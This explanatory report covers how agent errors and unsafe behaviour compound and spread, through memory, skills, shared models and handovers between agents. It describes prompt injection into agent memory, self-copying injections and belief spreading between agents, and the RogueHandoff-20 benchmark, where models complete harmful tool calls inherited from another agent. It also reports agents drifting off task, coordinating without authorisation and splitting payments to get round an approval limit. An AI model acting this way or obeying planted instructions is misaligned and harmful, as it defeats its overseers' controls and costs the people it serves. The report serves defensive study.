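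In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within the task had much less effect within three turns. This was one model in an unusual situation, so the result does not give a general rate of drift. The original run also shows how far an agent's methods can drift while its goal stays the same, because the model's search for a hidden piece of text had led it to look for cryptocurrency.

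### Memory that carries errors into later sessions

Ending a session clears the context but not the notes an agent has saved. Suppose the bakery's agent misreads a letter and records that the mill offers a 10% discount. The agent reads that note whenever it handles a bill from the mill, and underpays every time. In the compounding formula, a mistake ended one run and the next started fresh. With persistent memory, an early mistake can affect every later session, as if a hundred sessions were one long run.

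An attacker can also plant the false item. In prompt injection, an agent reads text and wrongly treats it as an instruction, such as a line in an email telling it to save a new account number for the mill. Syed and colleagues describe an early benchmark of 1,054 cases in which such attacks succeeded against an agent based on GPT-4 about a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues trace how planted text may get past a check on incoming material, enter the agent's memory and lead to a harmful action only when a later task retrieves it. By then the email is no longer in the context, and a payment to the new account looks like a routine use of the agent's own records.

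Experience from harmless tasks can also make agents less safe. Chen and colleagues cite experiments that found this effect both in web agents and in agents controlling a body in a physical or simulated environment. One way this can happen is that an agent applies a note beyond the situation in which it was true. "The owner approved this payment by phone" correctly records one approval, but an agent that treats it as a standing rule will stop asking. Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store an item from the authority to let it guide an action. A memory system could keep the note as history without treating it as approval for later payments.

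Removing a bad item from an agent's memory is harder than planting one. An attacker needs only one route from the stored item to an action, but a repair has to deal with every place the item may have reached, including summaries and procedures derived from it and other agents' memories. Much of the research Chen and colleagues cover is about keeping bad items out or blocking their effects. They found little evidence on whether repairs reach everything derived from a bad item, or still hold once the agent starts learning again.

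### Agents that rewrite their own tools

Some agents also turn their experience into new tools, written procedures known as skills, or changes to their own workflow. Chen and colleagues describe such an agent at time t as a combination of four parts: model parameters, memory, tools and skills, and workflow. After a task, the system proposes updates and commits at most one, and the resulting agent handles the next task. The other three parts may have changed many times since the developer tested the agent, even if the model is the same.

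The weak point is how the system selects which scripts to keep. Suppose the bakery's agent writes a script that pays invoices faster by skipping the check that the account number on the invoice matches the one on file. The next fifty invoices are all genuine, so the script works, and the system keeps it because it saves time. The script then pays the fifty-first, which is forged. Nothing malicious had entered the system before that invoice, but the script had proved useful only on genuine invoices, and the skipped check was there to catch forged ones.

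Chen and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism and do not claim that usefulness and safety generally conflict. An update can just as well add a missing check. But self-modification makes earlier tests less reliable, since the agent that passed them may differ from the one now making payments.

### Whether more capable agents are more reliable

Much of this would matter less if newer models made far fewer mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues checked for this improvement in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks from GAIA and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats.

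Overall reliability improved only slightly over those 24 months, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again under identical conditions. They handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the request was reworded. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but not reliably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

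Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measured reliability separately from accuracy, so their scores can stay flat while the error rate falls. Their consistency score for a task is (2q − 1)^2, where q is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. A model that progresses from never solving a task to solving it 70% of the time drops from 1 to 0.16, although any user would prefer the improved model. METR's lengthening horizons are evidence that errors on a given task have become rarer.

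The overall score also leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues found one of the clearer gains in safety. The newest models broke far fewer of the customer-service rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The study covers only two benchmarks, each with one harness, and a language model judged the violations. For deployers, the main lesson is that one success is weak evidence that an agent will succeed at the same task again. This matters more for an agent that sends payments without review than for a coding assistant whose user reviews each change.

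### Checkpoints, undo and fresh sessions

A checkpoint is a point in a run where something outside the model verifies the work so far. In the earlier 100-step run with a 1% error rate, if the only check comes at the end and the agent starts over after each failure, it needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 270 steps. With a perfect check after every ten steps, it repeats only the segment that failed and needs about 111 steps on average, plus about eleven checks, since each repeated segment has to be checked again.

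Zhao's experiment supports the idea. When the model received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to that of a short task. But restarting this way requires knowing the correct value. A program can supply it in arithmetic, and the bookkeeper can compare a payment list with the bank statement, but few people can quickly verify a half-finished legal argument. Asking the model to check itself is a poor substitute. When Sinha and colleagues tried it, some models improved at first but used up their context sooner, and others made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

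Undoing an agent's errors reduces the harm they do but doesn't make them less frequent. The system has to save its state before a risky step, and going back to that state discards any correct work done since. Some actions cannot be undone, but the harness can delay them. Holding each payment for an hour gives the bookkeeper time to cancel it, but every supplier is then paid an hour later. Zhang and colleagues include rollback for both an agent's actions and its memory, and the bakery would need both. If it restores its accounts but not the agent's notes, the false account number is still there for the next payment.

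The easiest measure is to start a fresh session, which removes old errors from the context. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they kept only the most recent turns. Their task suited this unusually well because the next step needed only the latest total from earlier turns. A bookkeeping agent may need an explanation from three weeks ago, and a restart loses whatever the handover note omits. If the hazard did fall during a task, frequent restarts would also return the agent to its most error-prone phase. A new session also leaves false entries in long-term memory, where the agent can read them again.

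## How one fault reaches many users through shared models and tools

Most agents share parts with many others. The model usually comes from one of a few developers, and the harness, tools and skills often come from suppliers with thousands of customers. A false entry in the memory of the bakery's agent costs one bakery money, but the same entry in an accounting tool that ten thousand businesses have connected to their agents can cost all of them money, although none of them made the mistake.

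A shared part can produce common-cause failures in two ways. Someone may compromise the part, which exposes everyone who installed it or gave it access to their systems. A shared model may also have a weakness of its own, which can affect every agent that runs on it even if no one tampers with it.

### What each link takes on trust

| Link | What can enter there | What others take on trust | Who could notice |
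|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A weakness from training, such as misreading decimal commas | That the model will behave as it did in the developer's tests | The developer, if enough deployers report the same error |
| Harness supplier | A security flaw, or an approval step that can fail | That the harness enforces the limits set in it | Security researchers, if the code is public |
| Tool or skill supplier | Malicious instructions, or a theft of customers' access keys | That the tool does only what its description claims | The supplier, or the marketplace that lists the tool |
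| Deployer | Permissions wider than the task needs | That somebody has reviewed the settings | The deployer's staff, from their logs |
| User | An ambiguous request, or a password pasted into it | That the agent's closing message is accurate | The user, by comparing it with the bank statement |
| Third party | A wrong payment, or misuse of data given to someone else | The whole chain, which they cannot see | The third party, usually after the harm |

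The parties best placed to notice a fault are mostly near the top of the chain, but the losses tend to fall near the bottom. The chain is longer for some agents than for others. In their survey of agent security, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents with no tools, agents with a fixed set of known tools, and agents that can use any tool. If an agent can use any tool, its deployer cannot list its suppliers in advance.

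Checking finished work is a poor way to find a fault that came from upstream. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) combined four harnesses with five models and gave each pairing 328 office tasks. Each task had harmful content planted in one place, such as a file, a skill or the agent's memory. Agents attempted or carried out a forbidden act in 68% of the 6,560 runs. They also completed the task in 97% of those unsafe runs, so a check that covered only task completion would have missed nearly all of them. The 68% figure doesn't measure risk in ordinary use, because every task contained an attack. Safety also depended on the combination of harness and model.

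### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Salesloft, the sales-software company that owns Drift, held access tokens for its customers' other software. A token is a digital key that lets one program access another without a password. Many of these tokens gave access to customers' Salesforce accounts, where companies keep sales and support records.

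According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that an intruder had been in Salesloft's code repositories from March 2025 and later took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Google's notice of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reported that the intruder used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August. Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were valid, not because of a flaw in its own software.

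Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published a timeline that shows how slowly news of the breach reached it and then its customers. The intruder entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August but did not indicate in its alert that day that anyone had stolen them, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim. It then searched the copied text and found 104 tokens for its own services, of the kind customers sometimes paste into support requests. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. On 2 September, three weeks after the intruder first got in, Cloudflare notified its customers, who had not chosen Drift and in many cases had probably never heard of it.

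Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. By September, The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected. The true number lies somewhere between, and Cloudflare wrote that hundreds of organisations were affected. According to Larsen and colleagues, the intruder mainly wanted passwords and keys to other systems, so one common cause could have started a separate cascade at each victim.

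Nothing in these accounts suggests that Drift's language model was at fault. An ordinary program holding the same tokens would have exposed the same data. The case matters for agents because they need access to other systems to be useful, so a successful supplier of agents holds access credentials from all its customers. Genuine Drift traffic came only from known internet addresses, so restricting each token to those addresses would have blocked requests from anywhere else.

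### Malicious skills and flaws in OpenClaw

The bakery could extend an OpenClaw agent with skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. An installed skill can use whatever access the agent has. At first, ClawHub did not scan skills or verify who made them, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills. Publishing a skill required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026).

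Criminals took advantage within weeks. On 2 February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that hundreds of the 3,016 skills it had analysed showed malicious characteristics. One account had published 314 skills, all malicious. It presented them as tools for tasks such as tracking shares, but they led users to install programs that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. An audit by the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, a count that later rose to 824, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). By 5 February, another team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. These counts overlap and use different criteria, so they cannot be added together.

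ClawHub responded by scanning every skill with VirusTotal's tools and blocking those judged malicious. OpenClaw's developers warned that this was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can do harm through plain-language instructions that match no known virus. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One steered users who asked financial questions towards products that paid its publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the list of products at any time after installation. Another had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. Skills can therefore cause both content harm, as the first did, and action harm, as the second did. OpenClaw removed all five after Unit 42 reported them.

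Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that ClawHub had grown from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days, which left far more to check. About 78% had no stars or comments from users. The median skill had 515 downloads, while the top 1% averaged about 20,000 each, so the reach of a fault depended heavily on which skill contained it.

Three automated scanners had all given verdicts on 61,990 skills, and they disagreed on 23,702 of them. Xiong and Zhang then had two security specialists judge a sample without seeing the verdicts. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the specialists thought needed a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills, and "needs a closer look" is a much lower standard than "malicious".

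Scanners also raise many false alarms. Marketplace reports at one point marked 46.8% of ClawHub's skills as suspicious. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 skills from several sources and compared flagged ones with the software projects they belonged to. Of 2,887 flagged cases, only 15 still looked suspicious. For instance, a skill that runs commands on a server is normal in a project for managing servers. This is a good reason to distrust the highest estimates, but it does not refute the February findings, because the comparison covered only skills with a public project behind them. The study also found seven abandoned projects whose names a stranger could take over, gaining control of 121 listed skills. A skill that was harmless when the bakery chose it could then come under a stranger's control without the bakery knowing.

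A flaw in OpenClaw itself affects more users than a bad skill does, because it affects everyone who runs the faulty version, whichever skills they have installed. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes one such flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that could have let an attacker take full control of a user's agent and run programs on the computer. The developers fixed it in version 2026.1.29, but the fix protected only users who updated. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories published between 31 January and 15 April. A month later the total was 602, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). Some of that increase reflects closer scrutiny, since a project may have few advisories because few people have looked for flaws.

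### When many agents make the same mistake

Suppose ten bakeries each have an agent that fails on 5% of working days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If every failure comes from a weakness in their shared model that affects all of them on the same days, the chance is 5%. Most real cases would fall in between. For example, if a shared fault stops all ten agents on 1% of days, and independent failures bring each agent's total to 5%, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is just over 1%.

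| Source of failures | Average failures per day | At least one agent fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| One-fifth shared | 0.5 | 34% | 1% |
| Entirely shared | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |

Even a small shared component makes it a realistic possibility that all ten bakeries fail on the same day. Each bakery has the same 5% risk in all three cases, so the average number of failures does not change, but days with any failure become rarer. The difference matters to anyone who depends on all ten, such as a mill waiting for ten payments or an insurer covering ten losses.

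Researchers call reliance on one shared system algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing breaks down. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, one after the other. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list, which contains the same errors. If both use their own staff, the second firm ranks the remaining candidates independently. They proved that, under some conditions, each firm does better by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together hire weaker candidates than if both had used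 their own staff.

That result depends on the firms competing for the same people. It might apply to agents that compete for the same suppliers or delivery slots, but it has little relevance to ten bakeries paying ten separate bills. The important factor for those bakeries is how often their models make mistakes on the same cases.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using more than 350 models. On one public set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this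 Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as their abilities increased, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models resembling themselves. This is a problem for deployers that use one model to check another.

Both studies relied largely on test questions, and two models may choose the same wrong answer because it is the most tempting one. An agent's task offers many more ways to go wrong than a multiple-choice question, so two failing agents may do different things. The studies therefore do not show how often payment agents would fail together, but they make it unsafe to assume that the agents fail independently. The ten-bakery example shows how much depends on that assumption.

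### What developers disclose about their agents

Deployers have little public information for judging whether their agents share a weakness with other deployers' agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents and found that most ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from internal safety tests, and the index found no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than of the model it runs on.

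A company may test thoroughly and publish nothing, so missing information doesn't prove that no tests were done. The index also describes agents as they were at the end of 2025. But a deployer cannot use results it has never seen. Zhou and colleagues found that safety varies with the harness, so tests of the model alone are a poor substitute. If developers don't disclose which model their products use, a bakery might buy a second agent as a backup and get the same model twice.

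### Knowing where components come from

Component provenance is a record of who made each part of a system, which version it is and whether anyone has altered it since. Software can check part of this record with digital signatures, which show whether a file still matches what its publisher released. ClawHub had no signatures at first and did not tie accounts to verified people, so the twelve accounts behind the February campaign looked like any other new accounts. Xiong and Zhang suggest that marketplaces also display which version of a skill a reviewer examined, when, and whether the reviewer was a person or a program.

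A signature proves where a file came from, but not that it is safe. The financial-advice skill that Unit 42 found fetched its list of products from a website each time it ran, so its behaviour could change while the file stayed the same. Provenance checks would not have stopped the Drift theft either, because both Drift and its tokens were genuine. A deployer can protect itself from a change of owner by staying on a version it has already reviewed, but it then misses security fixes. A bakery that had stayed on an early version of OpenClaw would still have the flaw that version 2026.1.29 fixed.

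Provenance is most useful after something has gone wrong. A company with an up-to-date list of its components and their access can find out in minutes whether it uses the faulty one and which keys to replace. Without such a list, it may have to disconnect every outside program and reconnect them one by one with new keys, as Cloudflare did with its Salesforce account.

### Whether a mix of models helps

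Using different models should make joint failures less likely, but the bakery would have to pay for, test and keep up with two models, and the second may be worse at the job. Each extra supplier could also lose the bakery's keys. The benefit may be small if good models fail on the same cases. Suppose one model prepares payments and gets 5% of them wrong, while a model from another developer checks them. If the checker misses one in twenty of those errors, as the bakery might expect, 0.25% of payments go out wrong. If it misses half of them, because both models find the same invoices hard, 2.5% go out wrong.

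A checker that works differently from a language model may be more useful than a second model. Ordinary code that compares account numbers is unlikely to misread an invoice the way a model does, and it costs almost nothing to run. Using two different models gives no protection if both agents read the same corrupted supplier list. A deployer therefore has to look for shared tools and data as well as shared models, and can measure the overlap by running both systems on its own past cases and counting the errors they have in common.

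Even where using different models makes simultaneous failures less likely, a deployer often has little reason to pay for that diversity. In the ten-bakery example, each bakery's risk is 5% whether or not the others use the same model, so each will sensibly buy the best model it can afford. If they all buy the same one, the mill and the insurer, which did not choose the model, bear the risk of ten failures on one day.

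## How unsafe behaviour spreads from agent to agent

Unsafe behaviour can spread whenever one agent's output reaches another agent that accepts it. The output can arrive through a direct message, a shared folder or a supplier list that several agents edit. If agents at ten bakeries read one another's work, they can all make the same mistake, even if each runs on a different model.

### What passes between agents

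In the simplest case, an agent passes on an error. Suppose the bakery's agent misreads an invoice and enters flour at €1.20 a kilo in a shared price list, when the mill charges €1.02. Other bakeries' agents then use the figure in their budgets without checking it. No attack is involved, and any agent that compared the entry with the mill's own prices would have stopped the error from spreading further.

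An agent can also pass on a self-copying instruction, which is a prompt injection that directs the agent to repeat the instruction in its own output and do whatever else the attacker wants. Comparing facts doesn't help, because the text may contain no false statements.

An unsafe strategy can spread from one agent to another without a false statement or an injected instruction. Suppose one agent gets around the bakery's €5,000 approval limit by splitting a large bill into small payments, then hands the half-finished job to another agent. The record of the work is accurate, but the second agent goes wrong if it treats the plan as approved just because another agent has started it.

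*TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, similarly distinguishes "misinformation amplification" from "malicious propagation". It also lists goal drift, in which each agent in a chain slightly reinterprets the task until the result no longer matches the user's request. The categories can overlap. For example, the bakeries' agents passed on a plain error when they copied the fraudster's account number from the shared supplier list, but that error began with an attack.

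### First deviation, contagion and recovery

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, uses epidemic theory to explain how a group of agents could go badly wrong even if each agent rarely does so alone. One motive for the paper was the discovery that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through a shared message board without authorisation. The explanation has three parts: a first deviation, contagion and recovery.

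A first deviation occurs when an agent working on a legitimate task finds a prohibited shortcut without getting it from another agent. The paper's term for this is "accidental mutation", although only the session's context changes, not the model. The same model can therefore misbehave in one session while working normally in a hundred others. Rare deviations add up over many decisions. If each decision independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a deviation, a company whose agents make 100,000 decisions a week has a 63% chance of at least one that week.

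Unsafe behaviour spreads only when a second agent receives the unsafe material and then acts on it or passes it on. An agent that receives the material but does neither counts as exposed, not infected.

An affected agent recovers when it detects its mistake and stops, or when someone outside resets or isolates it. It then no longer passes the behaviour on, but it has no lasting immunity and may be affected again if it encounters the same material.

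### The reproduction number

Suppose an affected agent hands work to two other agents an hour, and two hours pass on average before it corrects itself or someone stops it. It makes four contacts in that time. If each recipient has a 0.4 chance of adopting the behaviour, the agent affects 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 others on average. This average is the reproduction number, R:

R = d × q

Here q is the chance of adoption and d is the number of contacts before correction, which equals the hourly contact rate multiplied by the average time to correction.

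If each affected agent passes the behaviour to 1.6 others on average, successive generations average 1.6, 2.6 and 4.1 agents, and the behaviour can spread widely. It can also die out by chance. If every affected agent has exactly four contacts, there is a 13% chance that none of the first four recipients adopts the behaviour, and about a 23% chance that the chain dies out then or later before spreading widely. Growth also slows once few unaffected agents are left.

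Halving the time to correction reduces each affected agent's contacts to two and lowers R to 0.8. Each generation is then smaller on average than the last, and one seed leads to an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 affected agents, including itself. Keeping R below 1 prevents unlimited growth but still allows sizeable outbreaks. At R = 0.95, the average is 20 agents.

| Contacts before correction | Chance of adoption | R | Average number affected, including the seed |
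|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | Can grow until unaffected agents run short |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Halving the contacts between agents limits the spread of unsafe behaviour exactly as much as halving the chance that an agent adopts it on contact. Making first deviations rarer reduces the number of outbreaks but not how large each one grows.

Averages can also be misleading when agents differ. Suppose half the agents have a 0.8 chance of adopting what reaches them and the other half never do. If each agent has two contacts and the vulnerable agents deal only with one another, each affected agent affects 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 others, so the behaviour spreads. Using the average chance of 0.4 would give only 0.8 others, which wrongly implies that the spread would die out. For such cases, Wu and colleagues use a matrix of how many agents of each type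 an affected agent of each type goes on to affect. The reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the growth factor per generation once the pattern of spread has settled.

The formula treats each adoption as independent, but agents that share a model may all adopt a strategy or all reject it. It also assumes that one contact can be enough for an agent to adopt a strategy, whereas in threshold models a unit fails only after enough of its neighbours have failed. Wu and colleagues stress that R has to be measured in a particular deployment, but they did not measure it in any.

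### RogueHandoff-20

The RogueHandoff-20 benchmark tests whether an agent adopts another agent's unsafe behaviour. Its 20 scenarios cover work such as paying suppliers, issuing refunds, handling medical data and shutting down a model. In each one, the agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, a third that carries out a prohibited action and a fourth that completes the job safely.

Every model faced each scenario as a normal task, as a direct request for the prohibited action, and as another agent's unfinished work. To produce the unfinished work, the researchers had a version of Qwen-27B with weakened refusals inspect the situation and generate the harmful tool call, then ended the record before the call ran. The tested model received this record, presented as its own earlier work, with the message "Continue". The researchers counted harm only if a log outside the model's control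 showed that the tested model itself then executed the prohibited action.

The main results cover four "routes", each a model as offered by a particular provider. Each route ran every scenario once in each form, so 5% is one scenario.

| Route | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting unsafe work | Inherited minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | +5 points |
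| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | +45 points |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% | +35 points |

For every route, harm was far more common after inheriting unsafe work than on normal tasks. Comparing inherited work with direct requests is more informative, because the harmful goal is the same in both cases. For DeepSeek, nine scenarios ended in harm only when the model inherited the work, and none only after a direct request. The split was seven to none for the larger GLM model and seven to one for the smaller, which is weaker evidence. Qwen obeyed so many direct requests that there was little room for an increase, and its five-point difference means nothing on its own.

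Two other routes did not accept an unfinished tool call, so the researchers supplied the call as ordinary text. Harm was again more frequent when the model inherited work than when it received a direct request. The rate rose from 60% to 100% for another DeepSeek route and from 21% to 53% for a model that a third party sold as GPT-5.5.

The researchers also tested shortened versions of the inherited record. The smaller GLM model caused harm in 5% of scenarios with about a quarter of the record, 20% with half and 5% with three quarters, compared with 40% with the full record. In all six harmful cases with a partial record, the shortened version still contained a complete tool call. A ready-made action may therefore influence the model more than a long argument for it, although this part of the study was exploratory. DeepSeek caused no harm in its 60 runs with partial records, but it never completed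 the job safely either. It timed out in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved.

For that reason, Wu and colleagues warn against treating the harmless runs as a recovery rate. They also say that the benchmark does not show how rarely agents go wrong by themselves, since a true rate of harm of almost 14% could still produce no harm in 20 normal runs. The benchmark also does not demonstrate a spreading cascade, because each test covers one handover and no tested agent passed the behaviour on to another. The unsafe records all came from one altered model, and naturally occurring ones may be more or less persuasive.

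The set-up is also close to a worst case. The harmful call is the last thing in the context, it appears to be the agent's own work, and the only instruction is to continue. A message from another agent is easier to distinguish from the agent's own work, so the figures of 40% to 95% cannot be used directly as q in the formula. They are still a reason to test inherited work separately, because a model that refuses a request may still finish the same job for another agent.

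### When agents persuade one another

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested whether beliefs spread between agents through ordinary messages. They had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief to spread, using prompts they had refined over many rounds for this purpose. Some beliefs were mostly benign, such as devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over people. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end.

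In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the whale cause and started a project to preserve whale sounds. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well. The AI-supremacy belief spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Adoption dropped sharply when the first agent could reach the team only through a single intermediary. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions almost completely prevented adoption.

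Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. This is compatible with the higher figures from RogueHandoff-20, because it is harder to persuade a busy agent to adopt a new cause than to get it to finish a job that looks like its own. Their warning also worked against beliefs that had evolved among agents that had not been warned, but someone who knew about the defence could look for a version of those beliefs that gets past it.

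### Instructions that copy themselves

Researchers demonstrated self-copying attacks in simulations in 2024. In *Agent Smith*, an image in one agent's memory spread a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training) through a population of agents that interacted in pairs. *Prompt Infection* showed the same kind of spread with text. In both cases the agents were in direct contact, so a deployer could at least see which agents were communicating.

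*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) removed that contact. Each simulated user had a personal assistant with a private memory, and the assistants could not message one another. They only read and wrote the documents that their users exchanged. The researchers planted one contaminated document in each of 36 simulations with 3 to 12 assistants, and ran every simulation twice with each of four models.

The attacker's goal reached 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% on Kimi-K2.6, 85% on GPT-OSS-120B and 98% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An assistant that read a contaminated document usually adopted the goal, with a probability between 0.69 and 1.00 depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were contaminated, because affected assistants often failed to reproduce the goal in what they wrote. This low contact with contaminated documents (d in the formula)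 limited the spread more than resistance to the goal did.

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three contaminated documents, each assistant infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This number fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out, by which time the goal had reached 60% to 100% of the assistants. About 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most caused 69% of the spread. In one run, a single document caused 22 of the 30 infections and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after it first appeared.

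Wiping an assistant's memory does not end the outbreak if the document is still in circulation, because the assistant can pick up the instruction again the next time it reads the document. Chen and colleagues make the general point that a test which records only whether a defence blocked an event does not show whether the underlying cause was fixed.

These results come from attacks tuned to each model. The one for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development runs, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. The main version also needed assistants that could contact an outside service the attacker controlled, which a strict limit on outgoing connections would prevent. But a deliberate attacker may not be necessary. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that injections that copy themselves into emails, files and chat messages had emerged during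 adversarial training of its models, with no effect outside simulated tools.

### How honest errors grow in a team

Ordinary mistakes can spread without an attacker, and how far they spread depends on how the team is arranged. Suppose four agents each prepare a quarter of the bakery's payment list, each gets its part wrong 5% of the time, and a program joins the parts without checking them. The full list will contain an error about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95^4), 3.7 times the rate for one part. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that this multiple can never exceed the number of agents. If a coordinating agent catches and corrects half of the errors, the full list's error rate falls to about 10%.

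One agent that prepared all four parts with the same error rate per part would also produce a faulty list 19% of the time, because the extra errors come from the amount of work. A team is worse than a single agent only if splitting the job adds errors or removes a check, and it may be better if its members correct each other.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured which of these happens. The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept tools and computing budget the same. Independent agents worked separately, and their answers were put side by side. Decentralised agents debated each other. Centralised teams had a coordinator that reviewed the members' work, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct discussion.

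| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Extra turns compared with one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | None | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The trace-level amplification figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents generated, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent teams gave wrong answers 17 times as often, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed 53% of the tasks. In the paper, amplification measured by failed tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level figure also did not predict team performance once the researchers accounted for other features of coordination.

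Teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. Independent teams made 4.6% more. Discussion could also add errors. In hybrid teams, small calculation mistakes became slightly more common as rounding errors passed from agent to agent.

Teams that made fewer factual errors did not always finish more tasks, because discussion used up a fixed budget. Centralised teams solved 63% of the financial tasks, compared with 35% for a single agent, since different members could research filings and news at the same time. In a planning game based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, centralised teams solved 28%, compared with 57% for a single agent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so the ranking of the arrangements is more reliable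 than the exact percentages.

Huang and colleagues (2025) studied teams that contain faulty agents. According to a summary by Wu and colleagues, a team's resilience depends on its structure and can improve when members challenge each other's outputs or an inspector reviews the messages. Contact between agents can therefore lower R as well as raise it, because although a message that contains a mistake adds to d, an agent that questions a mistake shortens the time to correction.

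### Separating and inspecting agents

In their survey of agent defences, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that one agent's message should reach another as a limited contribution, never as an unverified command. The defences they review include separate memories for different agents, inspectors that check messages before other agents act on them, and monitors that look for unusual patterns in who messages whom. Operators also need to trace a failure back to the agent and message that caused it, because a fault is hard to contain without knowing where it is.

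Keeping agents separate is harder than it looks. Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of running agent tests from public code, in which the agents were supposed to work independently. In the default set-up of one of them, mini-SWE-agent, each agent had its own container (a closed-off software environment), but the containers shared a network, so a program in one could read a file from another. The researchers supplied the address, so this does not show that an agent would have found the route. Switching off the receiving container's network blocked the connection. Another system, Harbor, blocked the same kind of direct connection by giving each run its own network.

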